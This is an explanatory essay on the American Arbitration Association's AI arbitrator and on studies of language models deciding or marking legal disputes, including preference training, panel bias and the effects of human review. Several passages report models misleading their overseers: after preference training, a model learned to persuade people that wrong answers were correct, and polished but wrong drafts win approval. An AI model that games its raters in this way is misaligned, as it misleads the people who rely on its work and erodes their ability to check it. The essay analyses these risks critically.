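Suppose a roofer says that a builder owes it $40,000 for extra work, and the builder replies that it never gave the written approval the contract required. Both agree to use the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI arbitrator, which consists of several AI programs that each do part of the arbitration. Bridget McCormack, the AAA's chief executive when the arbitrator launched, calls it "a series of agents" in the association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*.

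AAA-ICDR describes the steps on its website. Each side submits its position, its evidence and the law it relies on. The AI summarises all of this, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then writes an account of the whole dispute, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties can comment on that too.

From then on, the parties see nothing until the award. The AI summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give feedback. Finally, it drafts an award that cites the evidence, and the arbitrator revises the award if necessary and signs it.

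The parties' corrections are a good safeguard against the AI overlooking evidence. The roofer would notice if the AI had missed an email in which the site manager told the roofer to go ahead. But the roofer would have no chance to object if the AI later decided that such an email doesn't count as written approval. Parties in ordinary arbitration don't usually see a draft either, but the arbitrator they chose weighs the evidence without first reading an AI's view of it.

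The tool handles only claims for money, and binding arbitration is not available in California, according to the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *Release Notes*. The AAA's website shows nine arbitrators on the tool's panel, while the organisation has more than 4,900 panelists in all. If those nine review most of the drafts, a company that uses the tool often could learn their habits fairly quickly.

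### What is public about its training?

The AAA trained the AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and expert-labelled examples and gave it a library of structured legal prompts (written instructions to the model), according to AAA-ICDR. QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, helped build the system, and construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback on every phase during testing. AAA-ICDR says in a video series about the tool that arbitrators in the pilot influenced how it identifies claims, evaluates evidence and explains its analysis.

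The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* adds that the system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

"Trained on 1,500 awards" could mean that the developers adjusted the model's internal settings until it imitated the awards, or that they left the model unchanged and let it look the awards up. If it looks them up, the developers could remove a bad award from the collection and check which awards the model had retrieved before a given decision. Both are much harder if training changed the model itself. In its announcement and answers to common questions, the AAA doesn't specify which method was used, name the underlying model, or report how many examples the experts labelled or how often they agreed with each other.

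AI tools can make things up even when they look up real documents. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which commercial legal research tools of this kind did so in 17 to 33 percent of their answers.

Diana Didia, the AAA's chief technology officer, said the aim was a system that can "emulate human judgment". The AAA says it tests the tool for reliability and bias, but it doesn't appear to have published results for either.

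### Savings without awards

The AAA's estimates of the time saved are hard to reconcile. The AAA says on its website that cases finish 20 to 25 percent faster. But Bloomberg Government reports that it has also said the tool cuts a case from 60 to 75 days down to 30 to 45 days. The midpoints of those ranges imply a reduction of about 44 percent.

The AAA also produced the estimated cost saving of 35 to 45 percent, and it would help to know where the saving comes from. Suppose an arbitrator would normally spend 12 hours reading the roofer's case and 8 hours writing the award. If she still reads everything, the AI can save her at most 8 hours, or 40 percent. To save more time, she would have to read less, which would make her a weaker check on the draft.

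The AAA could not have based any of these estimates on cases the tool had finished when it first published them. The tool had still not issued an award in March 2026, although parties had filed 580,000 cases of all kinds with the AAA in 2025. The AAA has since opened the tool to commercial disputes. The AAA plans to add cross-border cases and cases with more than two parties later, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

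### A practice run for one side

The AAA has also built a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding decision on its own dispute. The law firm Dechert says the simulator uses the same AI reasoning as the AI arbitrator and covers commercial and construction disputes. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* warns against confusing the two, because only the AI arbitrator is part of a process that ends in an award.

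Like the jacket seller with its trial filings, a builder with two hundred similar disputes could still use the simulator to compare several versions of its defence. How well this works would depend on the price, any limit on the number of runs, and how closely the two tools match.

A one-shot party could benefit too. The roofer might discover that its claim is weak before paying the $2,500 filing cost, or learn that it needs to find the site manager's email. If the AAA gave both sides the same number of free runs, the builder's advantage in a single case would shrink, although the builder would still learn from its other cases.

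### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

Outside researchers appear not to have published a test of the AI arbitrator itself, but they have tested general-purpose models. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment.

A woman is badly hurt in a car her friend is driving. Her pain, disfigurement and similar losses come to $750,000. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000 when the judges took part, while Nebraska law has no limit. The accident happened in one state and both people lived in the other, so the judge has to choose which state's law applies.

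The experiment had eight versions, which varied three things. In some versions the court was in Wyoming, which has a clear rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it was in South Dakota, where judges ask which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and then apply that state's law. The experiment's designers took this to be the state where both people lived. The versions also differed by swapping the states and by making either the injured woman or the driver more sympathetic, for instance by making someone a paramedic or a drug dealer.

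GPT-5 read the same briefs and legal sources as the judges and decided each version 25 times. It gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro matched it, and the other models did less well.

| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
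| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges' 52 percent is close to chance partly because of how the experiment defined an error. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. One judge chose the law of the accident state because the car rental, the medical treatment and the accident all took place there, which seems a reasonable reading of "most significant relationship".

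The Wyoming versions are a fairer test because the rule there is clear. If each version counts equally, judges followed the law about 77 percent of the time in Wyoming and 45 percent in South Dakota. So GPT-5 was still ahead in Wyoming, but by 23 points instead of 48. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks, and each version had fewer than eight judges on average.

The judges may have departed from the law deliberately in some cases. They applied the Kansas limit in 31 percent of cases, although it legally applied in 46 percent. Perhaps they thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman two-thirds of her damages. Whether that is a fault depends on what people want from a judge. The roofer and the builder wrote their own contract and would probably want an arbitrator to follow it, while someone facing a harsh rule might prefer a judge who looks for a way around it.

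GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent in the table because it always chose the law of the state where the two people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. Someone who tested it only on South Dakota cases would have thought it perfect. Running the same case again wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it gave the same answer each time.

The perfect scores are impressive, though they cover only eight versions of one dispute. GPT-5's answer was stable when it was asked the same question 25 times, but that is little evidence of how it would handle a different question. Posner and Saran also cite 2025 work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked older models which party should win each of a series of invented disputes. When asked again, some of those models changed their answers in up to half of the cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so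 none of these results directly measure how newer models perform.

### Precedent and sympathy in a war crimes appeal

In an earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal based on a real case at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether a conviction required that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Half of the versions included a precedent that supported his conviction, and the other half included one that pointed towards overturning it. The versions also varied in whether the general was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. Thirty-one federal judges and 91 law students had already decided the same case.

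Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o, like the students, followed precedent and ignored sympathy. The approximate rates at which each group upheld the conviction, calculated from their results, are less favorable to GPT-4o.

| | Precedent supported the conviction | Precedent went against it | Sympathetic general | Unsympathetic general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
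| Federal judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |

GPT-4o was more likely to overturn a conviction when precedent favoured doing so, but it still upheld about three-quarters of those convictions. Posner and Saran suggest that it may lean towards upholding the lower court. The precedents weren't binding, so this isn't exactly a mistake, but GPT-4o followed them only weakly. The judges did the opposite of what the precedents favoured, though chance may explain some of that because there were only 31 judges.

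The finding on sympathy is also less secure than it appears. Llama 4 Scout did respond to sympathy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the reverse effect at one of its two settings and no effect at the other. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o missed the cues because it received summaries of the longest documents. But they also report that the details about the general's character were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. GPT-4o's lack of response to sympathy may not be typical of other models.

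Small changes in the instructions also mattered. Sympathy didn't affect GPT-4o's decisions, even when it was told to take sympathy into account. But the general's character did affect its answer when it was asked to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of as a judge. An arbitration body that rewrites its prompts should therefore repeat its bias tests, even if the model hasn't changed.

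Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like a student. This doesn't quite follow, because students could be better than professionals at applying a precedent to a file and worse at most of the rest of a judge's job, such as managing a hearing or deciding whom to believe. Documents-only arbitration depends relatively little on those other skills.

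The judges also made slips unrelated to legal philosophy. Three of the 31 wrote reasons that supported one result and then chose the other, which GPT-4o never did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons, although it seems to have influenced them. Arbitrators may also omit such influences from their awards, so a developer who reads past awards to learn what influenced them could be misled.

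Posner and Saran add that their main conclusion wouldn't apply to models fine-tuned or trained further on human feedback, and that there is no evidence on how such models decide cases. The AAA's system may have had such training, so a good result for GPT-5 is at best indirect evidence of how well the AAA's system decides.

### Writing a judgment

Writing an award is harder than choosing between Kansas and Nebraska. Karp and colleagues tested three models on this harder task, using the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and a smaller Polish model called Bielik. They had the same time limits as the human candidates but could search a database of laws and past rulings.

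In the written part, a candidate reads a case and drafts a judgment. The official committee marked the models' drafts, and the researchers then had GPT-4o mark them by the same criteria. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

| | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

The committee's and GPT-4o's scores differed most on the use of legal provisions. The committee gave all three models 0 out of 30 because they cited the wrong provisions, cited ones that didn't exist, or copied them from the exam paper without interpreting them. GPT-4o gave each model 28, even though the researchers had supplied it with the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o also rated Bielik's draft about the same as the others, although the committee found a large difference between them.

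This evidence comes from only three answers to one exam, and the committee presumably knew that machines had written them. The models are also dated, and newer ones might well do better on the Polish exam, since GPT-4.1 also did badly in Posner and Saran's study, where newer models were perfect. Still, an arbitration body shouldn't rely on a second AI system to catch the first one's mistakes unless it has compared the second system's marks with experts' marks.

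The exam also shows the risk of tuning a system on old cases. The researchers' elaborate search procedure raised GPT-4.1's score from 78 to 88 percent on past multiple-choice exams. On the new exam, it raised the score only from 72 to 74 percent, and a simpler search did better. If the AAA tested its system only on disputes like those in its archive, the system may also do worse on new commercial cases than those tests suggested.

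The models were much better at routine checks. On 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 correctly answered about 98 percent of questions such as when someone had filed an appeal and whether they had paid the fee. A tribunal could use a model for these checks without using it to assess the merits.

The age of the models is one likely reason they did so well in one study and so badly in the other. Another is that GPT-5 received both sides' arguments and all the relevant law and had to pick one of two answers, whereas the Polish candidates had to work out which provisions mattered and write the reasoning. The AAA's tool falls between the two, since the parties supply the law but the AI has to draft a full award.

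### Agreeing with UMA's voters

Wen and colleagues tested models on 259 disputes over Polymarket bets that UMA's token holders had already settled by vote. They told each model to search the web for information from before the vote, asked it three times, and took its most common answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the token holders in 89.6 percent of the disputes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88 percent. A version of GPT-4o built for web search agreed least often, in 71.4 percent.

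Wen and colleagues treat the vote as the correct answer. But some of the voters may have bet on the outcome, and UMA pays voters for matching the majority. If the voters were wrong in 10 percent of these disputes, and each question had only two possible answers, DeepSeek could have earned the same agreement score by being right about 80 percent of the time or more than 99 percent of the time. The lower figure assumes that it repeated all of the voters' mistakes, and the higher one that it disagreed with them in exactly the cases they got wrong.

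The models may also have found news reports or comments that predicted the result of the vote. The paper doesn't report how many disputes ended in "No". If most did, a program that always answered "No" would also have scored well.

Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict from a bet's wording whether anyone would dispute it. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A hybrid system that plans to send easy cases to the AI and hard ones to people may therefore be unable to tell them apart in advance from their wording.

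Kleros has gone further and opened a court for AI jurors, the Automated Curation Court, with rules and fees adapted for them. In separate experiments, Kleros had models review past and current cases to compare their decisions with those of human jurors. Its project update for 2026 doesn't include how often the models and human jurors agreed.

Agreement among AI jurors on Kleros could be even less informative than agreement among human jurors. In Wen and colleagues' test, the model Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 249 of the 259 disputes. Three jurors who all used it would nearly always agree and collect their fees. Yet Qwen Max disagreed with UMA's voters in 28 disputes, and in at least 18 of those it gave the same answer all three times. Adding more copies to the jury would mostly repeat the same answer, whether or not it was right. Kleros could require jurors to use different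 models, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, and anonymous jurors could lie about which model they use.

### Does a human signature catch the mistakes?

The American Arbitration Association says the human arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting any errors in the draft, and it trains arbitrators to do this. Whether they catch the errors depends partly on how convincing a bad draft looks.

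The Polish committee's reaction is some evidence on this point. The experts were marking the judgments and therefore looking for mistakes, yet at first they thought the drafts were legally sound. One said of GPT-4.1's judgment that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The committee failed that judgment after reading it carefully. An arbitrator who receives a fixed fee and a well-written draft has less reason than the committee did to keep looking for mistakes.

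The annulled Quebec award shows that an experienced arbitrator can sign a document full of invented citations. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the court learned of the problem only through citations that anyone could look up. A draft that gives too little weight to the site manager's email can't be caught that way. Law360 asks how, without glaring signs like invented citations, anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI.

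The law firm Travers Smith thinks parties would be interested to know whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. The AAA could easily publish this, but the share of results that arbitrators changed would not by itself show how often the AI was wrong. If arbitrators change the result in 2 of every 100 drafts, the AI may have made two mistakes that they caught, or twenty mistakes of which they missed eighteen.

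The AAA could separate the two possibilities with an experiment that gives arbitrators the same file and randomly attaches a draft in favour of either the roofer or the builder. If 70 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second found for the roofer, the draft would have changed the result for about three arbitrators in ten. Around 85 arbitrators would usually be enough to detect an effect that large. A third group with no draft would show what arbitrators decide by themselves, and files with planted errors would show which kinds of mistake they overlook.

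The AAA could also have arbitrators read the parties' submissions and write half a page on who should win and why before opening the AI's analysis. In the roofer's case, the arbitrator would still save most of the eight hours of writing. The AAA could then compare these half-pages with the signed awards to see how often the AI's draft had changed an arbitrator's mind.

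## What does a model learn from a human panel's feedback?

When an arbitrator corrects a draft in the roofer's case, or picks the better of two, her feedback can become training data. AAA-ICDR has not disclosed whether it trains its AI arbitrator on choices between drafts. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* describes the training on expert-labelled examples only as further fine-tuning. LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) explains that construction awards were chosen because arbitrators usually give reasons in them, so the system could map how they analyse evidence. Both descriptions are consistent with preference training, but also with other methods.

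### From choices to scores

Preference training usually relies on a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every draft has a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often people should prefer one draft to the other:

P(panel prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent.

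The scores come from the reward model, which is often a language model with its last step altered to produce a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. For each choice that a panel member made, the training program calculates:

loss = −ln P(panel prefers the draft she chose)

The lower the probability the reward model gave the panelist's choice, the larger the loss. The program adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss.

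Suppose 100 people compare a draft in favour of the jacket seller with one in favour of the buyer, and 52 choose the seller's. If the two drafts start with equal scores, the predicted share is 50 percent, so training raises the score of the seller's draft until the prediction reaches 52 percent. Its lead is then ln(52 ÷ 48), or about 0.08. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook on a type of model that often generates images, explains more generally that minimising the training loss brings the predicted win rates into line with the human ones. At this stage, the scores still reflect how evenly the panel was split.

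The split can disappear in the next stage, when the developer trains the deciding model to write drafts that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the program maximises:

average score − τ × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models spread their probabilities, and τ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution. The new probability of each draft is proportional to:

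old probability × e^(score ÷ τ)

If the original model was equally likely to write either draft, the trained model's odds of writing a draft for the seller become (52 ÷ 48)^(1/τ). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that developers typically set τ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the panel's odds to a power between 10 and 100. In the paper's example, 80 percent of people prefer one answer, and a model trained with τ at 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999 percent of the time.

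### Three points in the jury pool

Buyers and sellers on Taobao's jury differed by only about 4 percentage points on average, though the gap was far larger among beginners. A model could make a modest gap like this much larger.

In a hypothetical class of close disputes that are too similar for the model to tell apart, buyer jurors vote for the seller 47 percent of the time and seller jurors do so 57 percent of the time. A pool with equal numbers of each votes for the seller 52 percent of the time. If 80 percent of the pool are buyers, that share falls to 49 percent (0.8 × 47 + 0.2 × 57).

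| How often the seller wins | Balanced pool | 80% buyers |
|---|---|---|
| One juror decides | 52% | 49% |
| Majority of a 13-person jury | 56% | 47% |
| Trained model, τ = 0.1 | 69% | 40% |
| Trained model, τ = 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 2% |
| Model that always gives the likelier answer | 100% | 0% |

The extra buyers among the jurors change only three votes in a hundred. This lowers sellers' win rate by 9 percentage points when thirteen-person juries decide the cases. If a model that always gives the likelier answer decides them instead, sellers go from winning every case in the class to losing every one.

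Chance can have the same effect as a biased pool. If the developer collects 100 votes from the balanced pool, there is about a 31 percent chance that most of them will favour the buyer, in which case the model will rule for the buyer every time. The developer would need roughly 1,700 votes on this one class of dispute to cut that risk to 5 percent.

Balancing the pool stops the buyers from outvoting the sellers, but the model still turns a 52 percent preference for sellers into a rule that sellers always win. A developer needs separate remedies for the makeup of the panel and for the way training exaggerates a narrow majority.

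### Keeping the doubt

Slocum and colleagues propose a remedy for this exaggeration. The usual penalty both keeps the model close to the original and keeps its answers varied, and their method controls these two effects separately. At one setting, the model reproduces the panel's vote shares, apart from the influence of the original model. When they tried the method on Mistral 7B, a small open model, it made the answers more varied with less loss of quality than making the model's word choices more random.

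The best results came from a compromise between the usual method and exact vote shares, though none of this work involved disputes. The compromise may have worked best partly because some disagreement is noise, and following the majority can filter out careless answers. Raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in the training data.

A model that reproduced the panel's vote shares would decide disputes by weighted lottery. An online marketplace could instead use the 52 percent to propose a compromise, such as a refund of $38.40 on the $80 jacket. A mediator could reasonably suggest that, but it would be an odd ruling because the jacket is either wool or not.

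It would be better to bring in people when the split is narrow. Suppose a tenth of all disputes are in the close class. If the model always gives the likelier answer, moving from a balanced pool to one with 80 percent buyers changes the result in all of them, or 10 percent of the caseload. If thirteen-person juries decide them, the same change in the pool lowers sellers' wins by about 0.9 percent of the caseload. Kwan and colleagues' simulations of Taobao also favoured sending close cases to experienced jurors.

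The operator should use the reward model's predicted vote share to identify close cases. The deciding model's confidence is unreliable for this, because the last stage of training pushes it towards certainty even when the panel was split. The predicted share may also be wrong for kinds of dispute the panel never saw.

### When experts split and models don't

A single score doesn't show whether a panel is unsure or divided. If every panel member finds a case hard and half of them pick each side, the two drafts get equal scores. They also get equal scores if all the buyers are certain the buyer is right and an equal number of sellers are certain of the opposite. The unsure panel might need better evidence, while the divided one might need a clearer rule. The developer can tell them apart only by recording who cast each vote.

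Experts can split in this way too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues had three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI models mark the same 15 exam answers, using the same reference answers and official marking rules. The examiners mostly agreed on 12 of the answers. The other three answers reached the right conclusion about a company's contract but left out the decisive section of the law, and the rules don't specify how to mark that omission. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

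The models didn't split the same way. On the three contested answers, 22 of the 26 models averaged at least 5, and three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, which scored them 1, 5.5 and 0.5, came near the strict examiner. The pattern held across developers, sizes and prices, so a panel of models from different companies would probably still have lacked the strict examiner's view.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the models adopted the majority's reading. That fairly describes some of them, but others gave marks closer to the examiners' average. The examiners gave one contested answer 1, 7 and 8, a mean of 5.3. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro both gave it 5.5, at least 1.5 marks away from every examiner's mark. A similar compromise in a dispute could hide from the losing party that one expert in three would have ruled for her.

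The study is small, and all three contested answers come from one question. It also doesn't show that preference training caused the agreement, because nobody had trained the models on these examiners' marks. But it does show why agreement among models can mislead. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement was 0.77 among the three models studied most closely and 0.36 among the examiners. Without the three contested answers, the scores were 0.79 and 0.73, so nearly all of the models' apparent advantage came from answers on which the experts really disagreed.

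A developer who chooses the model that agrees most with a panel will tend to reject one that reads the rules as the strict examiner does, and might also drop the examiner from the panel. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says developers must choose whether to remove people who give too many unexpected answers, and finds that they often don't fully state their reasons for such choices. Dropping everyone who is inconsistent could remove much of the panel. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that, in two widely used datasets, the typical rater routinely treats similar prompts inconsistently.

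Asking people to pick a single winner can also hide what they agree on. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three AI answers to questions about local life. Three people judged each question. For 79 percent of the 107 questions, at least two answers won majority support. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the country's different cultural perspectives, but the number alone is weak evidence of that. People accepted 65 percent of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced a similar result, about 80 percent.

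The method is still useful for disputes. The jacket buyer's panel might accept both a full refund on return of the jacket and a $40 refund without a return. If the developer asks the panel only which remedy is better, the reward model will treat the less popular one as a mistake.

### Labellers who guess the majority

So far, the panel members have all reported what they think. Developers often check people's work by comparing it with someone else's, which gives the people being checked a reason to report something other than what they think. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes comparing a labeller's answers with an expert's as common practice.

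*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls schemes that pay people for matching answers "disguised guessing games". Kleros has the same problem with its jurors, and UMA with its voters. In the jacket example, if labellers know that the pool leans slightly towards buyers and want to match the majority, they will all choose the buyer's draft. The developer then receives labels that all favour the buyer, although the labellers' real opinions were split 51 to 49. A training method that preserves vote shares can't recover that split, because it is missing from the labels.

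Raters can face pressure to agree even without a payment formula that rewards agreement. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a newspaper investigation into contract workers who rate Google's AI products. When two raters disagreed, they had to meet to resolve the difference. One worker said that in reality "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing answers. Google said that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models. The investigation is therefore evidence of how raters can come to agree, but it doesn't show that a model learned from their agreement.

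Test questions with known answers are a better check. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tried paying bonuses based on such questions, hidden among ordinary comparisons. The questions worked best when their answers were nearly certain and they looked like the other comparisons. They were better at revealing how people were working than the usual attention checks, which tell the reader to tick a particular box. An arbitration body that pays its labellers a flat fee could add similar bonuses, based on hidden disputes that have an obvious answer.

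Peer prediction, which Kleros is studying for its jurors, can work without known answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that in one version of it, with enough participants, nobody gains much by lying if everybody else is honest. The proof doesn't rule out an outcome in which everybody guesses.

A labeller may also want a particular side to win. Suppose nine labellers choose the seller's draft 49 percent of the time, and a tenth, who sells jackets herself, honestly prefers it 57 percent of the time. The average is 49.8 percent, so a model that always gives the likelier answer rules for buyers. If she instead chooses the seller's draft every time, the average rises to 54.1 percent and the model rules for sellers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues that labellers can steer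 a model by misreporting their preferences in this way. Some methods remove the incentive to misreport, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they involve a trade-off with the quality of the final model. A simpler precaution is to exclude anyone with many cases before the forum from the panel that trains its model.

### Reviewers who correct the model's own drafts

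An arbitration body that trains its drafting model on signed awards will partly be training the model on its own drafts. If an arbitrator accepts a wrong draft, the error enters the training data as if it were the arbitrator's own judgment.

Whether a model's error fades or lasts depends on how the model uses the reviewers' labels. Suppose a model starts out ruling for the buyer in every close dispute. The reviewers would favour the seller in 52 percent of these disputes if they decided alone. But they accept the model's draft whatever it says in 30 percent of cases, and decide the rest for themselves. Sellers then win 0.7 × 52, or about 36 percent, of the signed awards.

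If the next model copies that share, 36 percent of its drafts will favor the seller. The share rises to 47 percent after another round and 51 percent after a third, so the reviewers gradually correct the model.

If the next model always gives the more likely answer, it will again draft every case for the buyer, because buyers won 64 percent of the awards. The same thing happens in each later round, so the reviewers correct more than a third of the drafts without ever changing how the model drafts. If the first model had drafted every case for the seller, later models would have done the same with the same reviewers. In this example, the models keep drafting every case for the buyer even if reviewers defer to the draft in only 4 percent of cases.

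Reviewers tend to adopt a model's suggestions. In the experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labeled quotations that could reasonably take several labels, such as parents' remarks about vaccinating their children. Those who saw a language model's suggestions adopted them often enough to significantly change the mix of labels. They worked no faster but felt more confident. Arbitrators might resist more, since these workers earned about $12 an hour and had little reason to argue with the suggestions.

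The experiment also found that models scored better when the assisted labels served as the answer key. The jacket example shows why. Reviewers who decide alone agree 48 percent of the time with a model that always rules for the buyer. If they see the model's drafts first and defer to them in 30 percent of cases, agreement rises to 64 percent, so the model appears to have improved even though it hasn't changed.

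A developer can avoid most of this by training only on decisions that people made before they saw a draft. This takes more work because someone has to decide each case from scratch, but a small random sample would be enough to show whether the signed awards are drifting from what reviewers think.

### Drafts that win approval by their style

Even a panel that sees every draft fresh can favor a draft for its length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity among the common errors in preference data, since longer answers look more helpful. A long award with many headings may seem more careful than a short one that interprets the contract correctly.

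Suppose a panel picks the correct draft over the wrong one 60 percent of the time when both are equally well written, and the better-written draft 65 percent of the time when both reach the same result. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, being correct is worth 0.41 points and being better written is worth 0.62. If the two simply add up, the panel picks a polished wrong draft over a plain correct one 55 percent of the time. Choosing between only those two drafts, a model trained with τ at 0.1 would produce the polished wrong one 89 percent of the time.

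A draft that is both correct and polished would score higher still, so training doesn't always reward errors. The risk of rewarding them is greatest in hard cases, where the model can easily write well but can't find the right answer.

In the best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and co-authors gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading and programming questions were correct. After preference training, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24 percent for reading and 18 percent for programming. The models were small and are now old, and an arbitrator would have more than a few minutes. But a rater in the Guardian's investigation said her time limit for reading, checking and rating about 500 words had fallen from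 30 minutes to 15.

Legal writing seems to carry the same risk. The Polish exam committee failed the models' judgments only after reading them carefully. If its first impressions had served as preference labels, they would have trained the models to write more judgments of that kind.

Panels could keep good writing from swaying their choice of winner by judging the two separately. They could first read a one-page summary of each side's case, in the same format, and vote on the result before reading the full drafts. The developer could also mix in well-written drafts that reach a result known to be wrong. If the panel approves many of these, its other approvals aren't safe to train on.

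### Community Notes

Users of the social network X can attach short corrections or additions, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. Since a pilot began in July 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes too, but a very large panel of people still rates the notes and so determines which ones appear. The AI systems' developers can use these ratings to improve them.

X doesn't simply count the votes. In the basic version of its published formula, a program finds the numbers that best explain all the ratings:

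predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for support from people who share a note's leaning. The remaining support is the note's helpfulness score, and a note appears only if this score is high enough. A note therefore generally needs good ratings from people who usually disagree with each other.

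Giving buyers and sellers equal weight would have a large effect in the jacket dispute. Suppose 90 percent of buyers and 10 percent of sellers approve of one draft, while 60 percent of each group approves of another. In a pool with 80 percent buyers, the first draft wins with 74 percent approval. If each group has equal weight, it gets only 50 percent and the second draft wins. X's formula has a roughly similar effect, and it infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so nobody has to declare a side.

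Haiwen Li and co-authors, some of whom worked at X, proposed in 2025 that developers train note writers directly on these ratings. They also warned that a polished but misleading note could pass by persuading raters that it was helpful. Agreement between opposing groups gives some protection against partisanship, but much less against errors that both groups miss.

An arbitration body would also have to decide cases in which buyers and sellers can't agree on any draft. Most proposed notes never win enough support to appear, which does little harm because the post stays as it was. In a dispute, doing nothing leaves the $80 with whoever already has it. The formula would therefore be more useful for choosing training examples, or for finding cases that need a human, than for deciding who wins.

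### Testing a trained adjudicator

The most direct test for bias between the parties is to swap their roles. For example, a developer could take 400 disputes and make a second version of each, with the large seller and the individual swapped and the evidence unchanged. If the result changes in 40 disputes, and the large seller does better than the individual in 30 of those and worse in 10, chance is an unlikely explanation, though it could easily produce a split of 22 to 18.

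The law sometimes treats the two roles differently, for instance by giving consumers rights that traders don't have, so some results should change when the names are swapped. The test is clearest in disputes where the role has no legal significance, such as one between two firms over whether an email counts as written approval. The test also misses any bias in how the model weighs evidence. If the model gives too much weight to delivery records, which large sellers always have, swapping the names won't reveal it.

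A balanced panel can find that kind of bias, provided its members haven't seen the model's draft. The developer gives the panel and the model the same new cases and compares their decisions. But the overall rate of agreement is a poor measure. In the close class, a thirteen-person jury from the balanced pool rules for the seller 56 percent of the time, and a second jury from the same pool would agree with the first in about 51 percent of cases. A model that always rules for the seller would agree with the first jury in 56 percent of cases, so it would score higher than the second jury.

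The direction of the disagreements is more useful. When the two juries disagree, each is equally likely to have favoured the seller, but the always-seller model favours the seller in every disagreement with a jury. A report on such a test should therefore give the number of disagreements in each direction. It should also show separately how buyers and sellers on the panel voted, so that averaging doesn't hide a minority view like the strict Thai examiner's.

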